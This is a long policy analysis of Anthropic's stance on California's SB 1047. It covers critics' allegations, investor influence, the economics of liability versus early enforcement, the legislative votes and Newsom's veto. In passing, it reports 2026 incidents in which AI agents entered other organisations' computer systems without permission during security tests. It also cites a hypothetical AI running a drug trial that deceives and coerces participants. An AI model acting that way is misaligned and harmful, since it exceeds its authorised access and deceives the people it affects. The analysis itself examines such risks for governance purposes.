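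In the November 2025 case, the critic also conceded that OpenAI and the other large developers had behaved much worse than Anthropic, and that Amodei's August letter did more good than silence would have, because it undermined opponents who were predicting ruin for the industry. But the critic alleged that Anthropic's earlier opposition had made some organisations with ties to effective altruism less willing to spend money and effort on the bill. The critic named none of these organisations. If the allegation is true, some of the damage was among the bill's natural allies and would not appear in any official record.

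### Whether staff pressure changed Anthropic's position

The same unnamed sources say Anthropic's leaders first told employees that a "patchwork" of state laws would be terrible and that the company should support only federal legislation, which would have ruled out endorsing SB 1047. They say that after staff objected, the leaders softened their opposition and sent the Support if Amended letter. The critics conclude that Anthropic behaved better than its rivals only because it had to keep its employees happy.

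Some public evidence supports the first part of the story. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it said that frontier AI safety was best addressed at the federal level "instead of a patchwork of state regulations", but added that AI would not wait for Washington to agree. So its leaders held a mild version of this view in 2025, and could easily have expressed a stronger one inside the company in 2024. The argument was common across the industry, and OpenAI also used the word "patchwork" in its letter opposing SB 1047.

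There is less support for the claim that staff changed the leaders' minds. The researcher Lovely quoted about annoyed colleagues might have worked for any of the top companies, and those colleagues were reacting to a letter Anthropic had already sent. Some Anthropic employees signed the September statement supporting the bill, but they did so after Amodei had written to Newsom. The Anthropic employee who replied to the November 2025 case flatly denied that internal pressure explained the company's conduct.

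Even if the story is true, it is less damaging than critics suppose. Employees who joined Anthropic for its stated mission would have made it harder for its leaders to behave like those of any other company, as its defenders hoped they would. But the critics are right that this protection depends on employees knowing what the company's lobbyists are doing. The policy team reportedly told staff that there was "politics you're not aware of". That may well have been true, as it usually is in lobbying, but employees could not check it.

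### Amazon, Google and the cloud customer checks

Anthropic had commercial reasons to prefer a weaker law. Lovely puts Google and Amazon's investment in Anthropic at $6 billion and thinks that much money can affect a company's priorities. Jack Clark, Anthropic's policy chief, told Vox something similar in 2023, calling the incentives of corporations "horrendously warped, including ours".

Anthropic asked the legislature to delete a rule in the July text requiring companies that rent out large computing clusters to check the identity of customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model. Critics inferred that it did so for the sake of Amazon, one of its investors. The rule would hardly have affected Anthropic, which rents computing power from others, but it would have affected Amazon, one of the largest sellers. The same reasoning applies to Google, which also sells cloud computing,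 although the critics concentrated on Amazon.

Dempsey's own reasons were that the rule duplicated federal requirements and had nothing to do with the safety of developers. If he meant requirements that depended on President Biden's executive order on AI, a state law would have outlasted them, because Trump later revoked the order.

But the letters don't show Anthropic pushing hard on Amazon's behalf. The request was one of fifteen, and after the legislature refused it, Amodei mentioned it again only among his miscellaneous concerns and still judged the bill favourably. If protecting Amazon had been a main purpose, the refusal should have reduced Anthropic's support for the bill more. Critics claim that Anthropic lobbied very hard on this point in private, but have produced no document or named witness.

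Investors can influence a company without asking for anything. A defender of Anthropic argued that Amazon and Google had almost no formal power over it, and no guaranteed access to its models such as Microsoft might have had at OpenAI. Amodei later described a subtler kind of influence in a message, reported by Wired, about possible investors in the Persian Gulf. He wrote that the hope of money in future rounds could give investors "soft power" and make their requests a bit harder to resist. He was discussing different investors, and he meant to hold firm if they asked for anything. Still, he described the pressure that critics suspected in California, and a company under that pressure might drop a rule its investor disliked without the two ever discussing it.

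Self-interest could have pushed Anthropic either to support SB 1047 or to oppose it. One participant in the forum discussions pointed out that Anthropic was perhaps better placed than any other company to comply, because it already had an RSP and staff to carry it out. A law that forced its rivals to build the same systems might have helped it win customers. But the law would also have exposed Anthropic to fines, court orders and delays, and a company that plans to release the most powerful models has more to lose from those than one that lags behind. Nobody can infer the company's motives from its interests without knowing how its leaders weighed these effects.

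Critics were similarly suspicious of the August letter. They thought its wording, with no "support" in the subject line, would let Anthropic tell Amazon that it had never endorsed the bill and tell its own staff that it had. The letter did suit both audiences. According to Fortune (2024), Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed the harm to the industry, but that it remained wary of overly broad enforcement and expansive reporting requirements. But a company that was really undecided would have written the same kind of letter, so the wording alone doesn't show that Anthropic was playing to two audiences.

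### Who defended Anthropic, and why

Some people who wanted SB 1047 to pass welcomed the August letter. One was "really happy" to see it because Amodei had stated his views on the risks clearly. This supporter also thought it was fair to worry that overeager enforcement might backfire. They wished Anthropic had endorsed the bill and suspected that conflicts of interest were part of why it hadn't, but still considered the letter far better than OpenAI's.

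Others were less pleased because Amodei had written about people misusing AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons but not about AI systems escaping human control, which many rationalists fear most. In July, Dempsey had mentioned systems acting destructively on their own, so Anthropic had not abandoned the subject, but the omission worried people who thought loss of control was the risk the governor most needed to hear about.

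Critics also found it hard to reconcile Amodei's warning that serious misuse might be one to three years away with Anthropic's opposition to early enforcement and a state agency. One reply was that even if the danger is close, a state agency may not be the right body to deal with it. Anthropic might expect only the largest labs to have such models at first and to be able to contain them. Or it might expect smaller labs to follow soon, in which case the job would need the FBI and the intelligence agencies. The person who suggested these explanations was not sure of either. Both would explain Anthropic's doubts about the Frontier Model Division, but neither explains why the state should not have been able to sue over a plainly inadequate safety and security protocol, since that would need no new agency.

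The reaction to the November 2025 case was as much about its method as about Anthropic. One reader, who had known some of the critic's earlier targets, disclosed that about two-thirds of his wealth was in OpenAI shares. He thought the case was designed to lower trust in Anthropic rather than to find out what had happened. He wanted critics to measure Anthropic against a stated standard, such as how other AI companies or companies in general behave, and he thought "untrustworthy" was too vague to test. He also found it hard to tell what the critic knew from what the critic had inferred, and thought that leaders sometimes change their minds honestly.

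The critic asked him to name a specific factual error, and other readers agreed that motives and tone were beside the point if the company had broken its word. Both sides had a case. The criticism over SB 1047 has a real problem in mixing evidence with inference, since it presents a public letter, a misreading of that letter and a private tip with equal confidence. But that doesn't refute the parts that are well supported. Setting a standard would also hurt Anthropic in one respect, because it had asked people to judge it by a higher standard than other companies, which makes being better than OpenAI a weak defence.

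Several participants thought the real disagreement was about how dangerous AI is. People on both sides could accept every fact about the letters and still disagree about whether Anthropic had behaved well. To someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely, a company that bargains over a bill, improves parts of it and ends up lukewarm looks reasonable and better than its competitors. The same bargaining looks reckless to someone who thinks catastrophe is likely within a few years, since a weaker bill could lead to a great many deaths. One participant had moved from the second view to the first and changed his mind about Anthropic as a result.

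The evidence does not show a split between rationalists and effective altruists. Criticism and defence of Anthropic appeared on both communities' forums, and the November 2025 case was posted on both. Many people belong to both movements, and nobody polled either of them about the letters. Forum comments come from people who care enough to write them, so they can't show what most members thought. Participants disagreed more visibly about how likely a catastrophe was and how far anyone should trust a company's account of itself. Some of the sharpest disagreement was between Anthropic's employees and people who had once hoped the company would be different.

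## Whether liability after a catastrophe can replace enforcement before it

Anthropic's deterrence model depends on the claim that a company will work to prevent a catastrophe if it expects to pay for one. Economists have studied this claim for decades, mostly in relation to cars, factories and power stations, and know fairly well when it fails.

### When the harm is larger than the company

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models a company that chooses how much to spend on care, *x*. The chance of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as *x* rises, and an accident does a fixed amount of harm, *L*. The best amount of care for society minimises *x + p(x)L*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. At that point, one more dollar of care prevents one dollar of expected harm.

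If the company must pay for all the harm it causes, its own expected cost is also *x + p(x)L*, so it chooses the amount of care that is best for society. Officials don't have to prescribe precautions or even know which ones work. This makes liability attractive when companies understand the technology much better than the state does, as Dempsey argued they did.

The argument for relying on liability fails when the harm exceeds everything the company owns. Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay the full amount "judgment-proof". A company with assets of *y* can lose no more than *y*, so it chooses its spending on precautions, *x*, to minimise *x + p(x)y*, where *p(x)* is the probability of an accident, and ignores the rest of the harm.

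A participant in the forum discussions of Anthropic's July letter imagined a developer worth $5 billion that might cause either $1 billion or $400 billion of damage. The table adds an assumed 0.1 per cent annual risk of each catastrophe and repeats the exercise for a developer worth $800 billion. All the figures are illustrative.

| Developer's worth | Harm | Expected harm per year | Developer's expected loss per year | Share of the harm it takes into account |
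|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $1 billion | $1 million | $1 million | 100% |
| $5 billion | $400 billion | $400 million | $5 million | 1.25% |
| $800 billion | $400 billion | $400 million | $400 million | 100% |
| $800 billion | $1 trillion | $1 billion | $800 million | 80% |
| $800 billion | $10 trillion | $10 billion | $800 million | 8% |

In the second row, the company would spend at most $5 million a year to remove a risk that costs everyone else $400 million a year. The third row is closer to the position of the largest developers in 2026, when investors valued the leading AI companies at hundreds of billions of dollars. These developers could now pay for many disasters that would have bankrupted a frontier lab in 2024, but they would still fall far short of covering the damage from something like a severe pandemic.

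The higher valuations also overstate what a court could collect. Most of an AI company's value depends on expected future sales, and few customers would buy from a developer whose model had just caused a catastrophe. Victims might therefore recover much less than $800 billion. The prospect of losing their money would still give owners a reason to be careful, but if they would lose everything even without a lawsuit, the threat of one adds little.

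Smaller developers are still close to the second row. SB 1047 covered anyone who spent more than $100 million on training a large enough model, and a start-up worth a few billion dollars can raise that much. Amodei had worried about an industry in which two of five companies were careless. If the careless companies are also the poorest, liability gives them the weakest incentive to be careful.

Liability cannot compensate for human extinction, however much the company responsible is worth. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who wants liability to be the main tool for governing AI, accepts in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that nobody could sue afterwards. The company's owners would die too, which gives them a reason to be careful regardless of the law. But an owner who accepted a 0.1 per cent chance of dying in exchange for a great fortune would also be imposing that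 risk on eight billion people who get no share of the fortune.

### Why the standard of care matters

The figures above are based on strict liability, which applies however careful a company was. Anthropic proposed a milder negligence rule, and the legislature adopted it. Shavell showed that negligence can work better on a company that cannot pay. Under strict liability, taking care only makes a ruinous bill less likely, but under negligence a company that takes enough care owes nothing.

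Suppose the $5 billion developer could halve its risk of causing the $400 billion catastrophe by spending $4 million a year on better tests. Society's expected loss would fall by $200 million a year. Under strict liability, the developer's own expected loss would fall from $5 million to $2.5 million, so it would not buy the tests. Under a negligence rule, its expected loss would fall to zero if courts accepted the tests as reasonable care, so it would buy them. If the tests cost $50 million a year, it would refuse under either rule, although they would still save society four times what they cost.

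This helps Anthropic's case, because its version of liability would have suffered less from the judgment-proof problem than critics assumed. But Shavell's model assumes that everyone knows what counts as due care, and Dempsey's main objection to early enforcement was that nobody yet knew what a good safety plan looked like. A company that cannot be sure $4 million of tests will satisfy a jury has less reason to buy them. A jury is better informed than a regulator because it knows what went wrong, but the company has to choose its precautions years earlier.

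Dempsey also predicted that companies with "skin in the game" would experiment with ways of reducing risk. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that only strict liability gives them a reason to experiment, because reasonable care requires only well-established practices. He may be too pessimistic about SB 1047, which told courts to consider how rigorously a company had investigated its risks. A company that did no research could have lost on that point, but one that did as much as its rivals probably would not have, even if all of them did too little.

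Court judgments can also take years or even decades, and most claims settle first, according to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024). Victims must prove that a particular model contributed to their injury, but someone whose bank password was stolen may never learn that the thief used AI. Judges sometimes limit damages for very large disasters because they consider enormous awards unfair. To address the delay, Weil proposes legislation that makes the rules clear in advance, since companies respond to the liability they expect. SB 1047's clause on reasonable care would have clarified some of these rules.

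### Insurance, near misses and private regulators

A company that can't pay for a catastrophe has little reason to insure itself against one. If the $5 billion developer bought $400 billion of cover, almost 99 per cent of the premium would go towards losses it could otherwise leave to the victims.

Lawmakers could make the insurance compulsory. A fairly priced policy would cost $400 million a year, equal to the expected harm, and the developer could lower the premium by showing that its models were safer. Shavell found that the result depends on whether the insurer can observe how careful the developer is. If it can, and sets the premium accordingly, the developer takes the right amount of care. If it can't, full insurance removes the developer's financial reason for taking any care, and the public may be worse off than if the developer were uninsured and stood to lose its own assets.

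An insurer could probably check whether a developer encrypts its model's weights or has run a particular test, but it would find it much harder to tell whether researchers follow up a strange result or explain it away. Compulsory insurance would therefore work better against theft of the weights than against dangers that depend on the researchers' judgement.

Weil wants the amount of insurance required to grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could not release a model unless it could buy an affordable policy or raise enough money to insure itself. He acknowledges that this is partly regulation before harm. In practice it would be a licence, with an insurance company deciding who gets one. He was still recommending the insurance requirement in 2026, along with strict liability and punitive damages, according to an announcement of a talk he was to give (Harvard College, 2026).

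Insurers have limits too, and no policy could cover the worst catastrophes. Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power, and in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 it required operators to insure themselves up to a cap and left the public to bear the remaining losses. Weil rejects this approach for AI. He argues that engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe but nobody knows how to do the same for an arbitrarily capable AI system, so developers should keep bearing the risk of the worst outcomes.

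For those outcomes he proposes punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. Since nobody could enforce a judgment after the worst catastrophes, he would make companies pay for the risk when a smaller failure reveals it. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives and coerces 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm, so compensation comes to $10 million. The jury also finds that releasing such a system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. Each victim would therefore receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

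American law makes this difficult. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they hesitate to set them at a high multiple of the compensation, while Weil's example uses a multiple of 200. Someone would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened. Weil replies that regulators must estimate the same risk, and before they have seen the system fail.

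The scheme also needs smaller failures to happen first. If only one in ten of these dangerous releases led to a lawsuit, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk, unless the jury raised the award to $20 billion. Weil accepts this limit, and he accepts that companies might learn to prevent the small failures that get them sued without reducing the chance of a large one. He would make the award depend on whether the precautions that prevent the small harm would also reduce the large risk.

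In his letter to Newsom, Amodei mentioned private regulators as another way to give companies stronger incentives, and linked to *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023), which Jack Clark of Anthropic co-wrote. Under this proposal, governments would decide what results they want, license private regulators to achieve them, and require AI developers to hire one. Developers could choose and switch between regulators, which would compete on cost and convenience. The government would test the regulators' results and revoke the licences of those that fell short.

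The paper's 2026 version applies this to biological weapons. The government sets a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed company that attacks models to find their weaknesses. A panel of experts grants the licences, at first under the general principle that testing must justify "high confidence" that terrorists could not use the model to make certain toxins. The panel makes its requirements more specific as the science improves.

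Hadfield and Clark agree with Dempsey that governments can't keep up with the technology. But he wanted each company to decide what went into its safety plan, while they object to executives setting standards that elected governments ought to control. The regulators they propose would check a model before anyone was hurt, and the government could authorise them to fine developers. If California had adopted this in 2024, the state would have had more control over companies before a catastrophe than the Frontier Model Division would have given it. Someone can therefore share Anthropic's doubts about official expertise and still support early enforcement.

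Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that a regulator that depends on developers for its income may go easy on them, as credit-rating agencies did with banks before the 2008 financial crisis. They also note that if only two or three companies build frontier models, there may not be enough business to keep several regulators competing. The government would also need its own experts to audit the regulators, and the money to pay them.

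*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes letting developers choose to be certified by a government-approved private body and in return be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Dempsey, by contrast, regarded shared liability for misuse as the core of his proposal. Under Ball's scheme, a careless certifier could leave the public without a good check before harm occurs or a legal claim afterwards.

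Shavell also considered remedies that Anthropic did not want. Criminal penalties can deter people whose companies have too little to lose, but Dempsey asked the legislature to remove them from SB 1047. Lawmakers can also make a company's wealthier partners liable, which helps if the partners can control what it does. A minimum asset requirement, which Shavell (2005) examined, would keep out companies that could easily pay for the expected harm but not for the worst case. Direct safety regulation works immediately, but only as well as officials can design it.

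### The case against enforcing early

That qualification is the basis of Anthropic's case. If officials choose the wrong precautions, companies still have to pay for them, and the public may wrongly think a danger is under control.

China offers an example of detailed rules. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese technical standard under which a developer must keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords and at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of these questions. A company can easily tell whether it has complied. But nobody knows how the standard affects the cost and quality of models, and a high score on 500 questions is weak evidence that a model would withstand someone who spends a month looking for harmful questions it will answer.

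Dempsey feared something like this when he warned of "locking the industry in" to poor practices, although the July text was much less detailed and let companies write their own tests.

Weil gives a more general version of the argument. If a precaution is obviously worthwhile, a company that expects to pay for disasters will probably take it without being told. If the benefit is doubtful, officials have to guess, and they will make some rules too strict and others too lax. Rules also spread established practices well but do little to make companies look for new ones. However, a company that can't pay for the disaster may skip even an obvious precaution.

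Van der Merwe and colleagues add two advantages of courts. Courts can judge each case on its facts when the technology changes faster than the rules, and companies find it harder to capture many courts across fifty states than a single agency. Even so, van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over liability if they could have only one, largely because liability can't deter harms that exceed a company's assets.

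The state's lack of expertise was a problem, but federal guidance might have helped. Amodei told Newsom that the federal AI Safety Institute would probably publish guidance based on its work with companies including Anthropic, and that California could use it in its own rules. He gave this as a reason a state could regulate national security risks. Such guidance would also partly address Dempsey's complaint that state officials had never built a frontier model.

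The July text's fines before a catastrophe were also smaller than either side implied. A $5 billion developer that spent $100 million on computing power could have been liable for up to $10 million for a first violation. If the state had an even chance of catching a bad plan, the expected fine was $5 million, the same as the developer's expected loss in a year from the $400 billion catastrophe. Together, the expected fine and loss would have given the developer reason to spend $10 million to prevent $400 million of expected harm.

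A court order binds a poor company as much as a rich one, so it does not have this weakness. The August text therefore probably kept the more useful of the two early powers for dealing with developers with the least to lose, if judges had been willing to use it.

### What bad guidance would have cost

The critic thought the Frontier Model Division was worth having if it had a 20 to 40 per cent chance of producing good guidance. This assumed that bad guidance would be useless rather than harmful, and would cost little.

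Let *p* be the chance of good guidance, *B* its benefit and *C* the harm from bad guidance. Ignoring its budget, the agency is worth having if *pB* is greater than *(1 − p)C*. If *p* is 20 per cent, the harm from bad guidance must be less than a quarter of the benefit of good guidance. If *p* is 40 per cent, it must be less than two-thirds.

Suppose good guidance would have cut the yearly risk of a $400 billion catastrophe from 0.1 to 0.09 per cent, a benefit worth $40 million a year. If the agency had a 20 per cent chance of producing good guidance, the expected benefit would exceed the expected cost as long as bad guidance cost less than $10 million a year. At $500,000 a year each, that would pay for 20 safety specialists, or four at each of five companies. Four people could plausibly handle an official document that their company only has to "consider", but they might not be enough if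 the document also shaped what juries expected.

Salaries are also the smaller part of the cost. Safety specialists are scarce, and those four might otherwise have been testing for a danger that nobody had noticed. If their absence from that work raised the yearly risk from 0.1 to 0.1025 per cent, the expected loss would rise by $10 million.

People who think catastrophe is likely tend to find the critic's argument convincing. They are right to if bad guidance wastes only staff time, because the benefit grows with the danger while the salaries stay the same. But if bad guidance takes people away from real safety work, the harm it does also grows with the danger, and a higher estimate of the risk doesn't help settle the matter. The answer then depends on how free a company is to ignore bad advice, and the critic's guess is reasonable only if the guidance is truly optional.

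### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission during security tests. As far as is publicly known, the damage was well below the $500 million at which SB 1047 would have counted a cyberattack as a critical harm, so the incidents are a useful test of how each approach works when a failure falls short of a catastrophe.

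In 2024, Van der Merwe and colleagues imagined a similar case, in which researchers ask a model to write a computer worm and the worm escapes through a flaw in the test environment. They thought existing law might already make a careless developer pay for the damage. Organisations the agents broke into could therefore have tried to sue for their losses with or without SB 1047. The versions of the bill differ in what they would have let the state do, assuming the models were large enough to be covered.

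| | July text | Anthropic's proposal | August text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting the incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Fines | For any breach of the safety duties | If the company had no published SSP, ignored it or lied about it, or if catastrophe was imminent | For a breach that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or an imminent risk to public safety |
| Court orders | If the model had caused injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk | On the same narrow grounds as fines | For any breach, under the courts' general rules |
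| New liability clause | None, but proposed jury instructions | Would not apply, because there was no catastrophe | Would not apply, because there was no critical harm |

The break-ins would not themselves have violated SB 1047, because the bill regulated a developer's precautions against much larger harms. Under the July text, the Attorney General would have had to show, for example, that the SSP had no adequate plan for agents that left their test environment. If a model had cost $1 billion in computing power, the fine could have reached $100 million, even if the agents had done little damage. The developer would have replied that entering another company's systems is far less serious than a $500 million attack on critical infrastructure, and it might have won.

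Under Anthropic's proposal, the result would have depended on what the company had promised. If it had promised in its SSP to isolate test environments from the internet, and someone connected one by mistake, the state could have sued it for failing to implement the plan. If the SSP never mentioned test environments, the state could probably have done nothing, so a company would again have faced less legal risk by promising less.

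This case also supports Dempsey's argument about immature science less than a dispute over biological weapons would. An inspector can check whether a test system can reach the internet, or whether anyone is watching the agents' activity, without new research. Experienced companies got such things wrong, so a small state agency might have missed the same mistakes. But a second check would have cost little, and a company cannot reasonably say that nobody knows whether isolation matters.

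The break-ins help Weil's argument in one respect, because his scheme needs small failures to come before large ones. Suppose a break-in cost its victims $10 million, and a jury found that the same carelessness had carried a 0.01 per cent chance of a $1 trillion disaster. Weil would add $100 million in punitive damages, which would reflect the danger much better than the $10 million alone. But the victims might prefer to settle quietly before a jury could award the larger sum.

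Awards of that size would also give developers a reason to know less about their own models. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warns that liability discourages companies from investigating and disclosing new risks, since their records may help someone sue them. He defends negligence as the best basis for lawsuits over AI, but calls liability on its own "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse", and wants the government or neutral experts to check companies' work before harm occurs. Dempsey's proposal would have partly addressed this problem by requiring companies to publish an SSP and tell the truth about it, though they could still have left awkward questions out of the plan.

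## Whether Anthropic's stance changed the bill's fate

The Anthropic employee who denied that the company had tried to kill SB 1047 described its proposals as a move from "a strong but non-viable bill towards a weaker but viable approach". A sceptical forum participant asked whether strong support for the bill from one of the three or so major companies "wouldn't much increase its chances of getting passed". The sceptic also asked how Anthropic's leaders could have been so sure the bill wasn't viable, and why they couldn't have called it the best option as it stood, but acknowledged that some context might be missing. The reply was that politics at this level takes expertise and a lot of specific context.

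The employee acknowledged that Newsom vetoed the weaker bill anyway. The veto doesn't refute the defence, because a bill can be worth trying for and still fail. But the votes, lobbying letters and Newsom's veto message help show who could have stopped the bill and what might have changed their minds.

### The votes in the legislature

The bill had little trouble in the legislature before Anthropic got involved, and only one senator voted against it in May. The Assembly Appropriations Committee could still have blocked it, and outsiders can't tell whether Wicks, the committee's chair, would have released it without the August amendments.

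On 28 August the Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 votes to 16, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024). Wicks and the Speaker, Robert Rivas, both voted for it. Another 15 members did not vote, according to FastDemocracy. The Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes the next day, 30–9. Scott Alexander's account on Astral Codex Ten gives totals of 49–15 and 29–9, which do not match the official record.

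Opposition in the Senate grew from one vote to nine even though amendments removed the bill's early fines and the new agency it would have created. The two votes are not directly comparable, because the June rewrite had made some duties stricter and opponents campaigned hard over the summer.

Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 54 of 80 votes in the Assembly and 27 of 40 in the Senate. The bill's 30 votes in the Senate would have been enough, but its 48 in the Assembly were six short. The legislature had not overridden a veto since 1979, and the bill's supporters did not expect it to override Newsom, so in practice the bill needed his signature.

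The public evidence is against the claim that the July text was "non-viable" if that meant the legislature would have rejected it. The claim is more plausible if it meant that Newsom would have vetoed it. At a symposium in Berkeley earlier in 2024, he had warned of what might happen "if we over-regulate, if we overindulge, if we chase a shiny object". In mid-August, after the committee released the amended bill, 69 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put its chance of passing at 40 per cent. They were probably thinking of a veto, because hardly anyone expected the legislature to reject the bill.

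### Who changed sides after the August amendments

In July, Dempsey had predicted that a narrower bill would win wider support. Anthropic moved from conditional support to a cautious, favourable judgement of the bill. Samuel Hammond, a think-tank fellow who had opposed the bill, called the amended version "a very reasonable bill". Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, said the changes further addressed his two main concerns.

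The organised opponents did not move:

- **House Democrats, 19 August.** Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo told Speaker Rivas that the author had made "great improvements" but that "substantial problems" remained, and asked him not to let the bill pass (House Science Committee Democrats). He voted for it nine days later.
- **OpenAI, 21 August.** Kwon announced the company's opposition and requested no amendments.
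- **The national business lobby, 22 August.** The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the bill premature and urged Newsom to veto it. Its letter did not discuss the amendments.
- **Eight trade and policy groups, 28 August.** In a joint letter published by NetChoice (2024), they acknowledged that the bill's supporters had amended it "in good faith" but still wanted a veto. The date comes from Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024).
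- **Software and electronics companies, 30 August.** Two more trade associations asked for a veto the day after the final vote, warning of damage to innovation, California's economy and national security (SIIA, 2024).
- **California's business lobby, 6 September.** The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and 13 allies told Newsom that the amendments had only touched issues "at the edges". The allies included the National Venture Capital Association and TechNet, the trade association to which Anthropic belonged.

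Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that campaigned most loudly against the bill, set out its objections in a letter to Wiener on 2 August (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). The letter came before the amendments, so it cannot show what the firm thought of the final text. But Alexander names the firm's Martin Casado among the opponents who were ungracious in victory after the veto, so the amendments had evidently not satisfied him.

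### Why narrowing the bill did not satisfy them

The legislature adopted only about half of what Anthropic wanted, so Dempsey could fairly say his forecast was never fully tested. The opponents' letters suggest that adopting the rest would not have helped much.

The August amendments removed the bill's perjury provision, as Anthropic had asked, but this did not win over other opponents. Andreessen Horowitz had devoted a whole section of its letter to the fear that executives would face criminal liability for misjudging a risk. Three weeks after the amendments, though, the California Chamber of Commerce cited perjury as an example of a peripheral issue. The Chamber may never have cared as much about perjury as Andreessen Horowitz did.

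The Chamber's main complaint was that a developer would be liable if someone else modified its model and caused harm, which it compared to holding an engine maker liable for every car built around its engine. That was unfair to the August text, which required reasonable care and did not make anyone automatically liable. But liability was also the core of Anthropic's proposal, and many of the bill's opponents disliked the threat of lawsuits at least as much as early enforcement.

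Other objections concerned open-source models. On 15 August, Lofgren, Eshoo and six other California Democrats in Congress had asked Newsom to veto the bill. According to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024), they thought it unreasonable to expect developers to "completely control what end users do with their products". Four days later, Lofgren and Eshoo added that California could not stop someone in another state from publishing a modified model, which Californians could then download. They wanted federal controls on the physical tools for making weapons instead. Anthropic's fifteen requests did little for developers who publish their models, apart from changing the fine-tuning threshold.

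The eight groups that wrote on 28 August rejected the bill's whole approach because it regulated how companies develop models instead of how people misuse them. They also called the harms "entirely theoretical". Anthropic disagreed on both points, and no version of the bill it would have supported could have met either objection.

Some opponents had misunderstood the bill, and amendments do little to correct a misunderstanding. Andreessen Horowitz, for example, warned that at least three existing models had already passed 3 × 10^25 training operations. But that was the threshold for fine-tuning a model the bill already covered. The three were original models below the main threshold of 10^26, so the bill would not have applied to them.

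A few of Anthropic's requests did match what opponents wanted. The Chamber called the cloud customer checks "industry-killing", and the legislature refused Anthropic's request to delete them. This is the best argument that adopting more of Anthropic's proposal would have won the bill more support. However, Anthropic's advice on whistleblowers might have lost the bill some support. Lofgren and Eshoo told Rivas that they would support the bill's whistleblower protections, which Anthropic wanted to narrow. They also praised the new public reporting requirements, which resemble Anthropic's request that companies publish their SSPs.

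### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected to the bill on three grounds.

Newsom thought the size of a model was the wrong test. He argued that the bill might give the public "a false sense of security" by regulating only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones could turn out to be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill would hold a large system to strict standards even when it did something trivial, and took no account of whether a system made critical decisions, handled sensitive data or worked in a high-risk setting. Finally, he wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving, so that the law could keep pace with the technology.

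Newsom agreed with Wiener on many points. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, that "safety protocols must be adopted", and that the state might well have to act alone if Congress did not. In the previous 30 days, he had also signed more than a dozen other AI bills addressing what he called specific, known risks.

The table compares his reasons with Anthropic's position.

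| Newsom's view | Anthropic's position in 2024 |
|---|---|
| A threshold based on size and cost misses dangerous smaller models | Accepted a $100 million threshold, and wanted the state to be able only to raise the computing threshold |
| The bill should consider where and how people use a system | Did not raise this |
| Methods for preventing catastrophes are changing quickly, so the law must adapt | Made the same argument in July and August |
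| The state needs proactive safeguards and must not wait for a catastrophe | Wanted the law to require SSPs, but to rely mainly on liability after a catastrophe |
| California may regulate national security risks if Congress does not | Agreed, because it doubted that Congress would act in time |

None of Anthropic's requested changes would have addressed Newsom's objection about size, and raising thresholds would have made the problem he described slightly worse. Amodei's remaining concerns included the auditors, the injunctions, the deadline for incident reports and the whistleblower rules, none of which Newsom mentioned. He mentioned the cloud providers' duties only when summarising the bill. His statement that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's main request, although the bill he vetoed would have allowed the state to act before one.

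Anthropic might have helped Newsom with the argument that the science was immature. Amodei had concluded from it that the law should be flexible, while Newsom used much the same premise to justify a veto. But Newsom could have found it elsewhere. Lofgren and Eshoo had written that the bill lacked an "evidentiary basis", and they had copied him in. After the veto, Lofgren repeated in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) that any framework should rest on "empirical data", which is close to Newsom's wording.

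Newsom's reasons for the veto most closely match the California Chamber of Commerce's letter, which reached him three weeks earlier. The Chamber objected that the bill equated size with risk, and was therefore both too broad and too narrow. It proposed waiting and building on the work of the US AI Safety Institute, which Newsom also cited as an example of the evidence-based work he wanted. Amodei had mentioned the institute too, but as a reason California could regulate these risks competently. The similarity doesn't prove that Newsom's staff took their arguments from the Chamber, but those arguments are closer to its letter than to Amodei's.

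Newsom vetoed the bill, as OpenAI wanted, but he rejected the company's central argument against it. Kwon had argued for OpenAI that California had no role in regulating the national security risks of AI. Newsom wrote "I disagree" in response to people who held that view.

### What the bill's supporters said about the veto

Senator Scott Wiener's side did not think the veto message reflected a coherent view. In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that Newsom faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Mowshowitz wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the safeguards Newsom described mostly amounted to having a policy, saying what it was and following it.

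Alexander, more rudely, doubted that anyone opposed the bill because it failed to regulate small models. He was wrong to say that nobody had raised the point, since the Chamber had raised it in its letter, but he was right that the Chamber didn't want the state to regulate small models too. A governor who was really worried about small models would have needed a stricter bill, which few of the people urging a veto would have supported.

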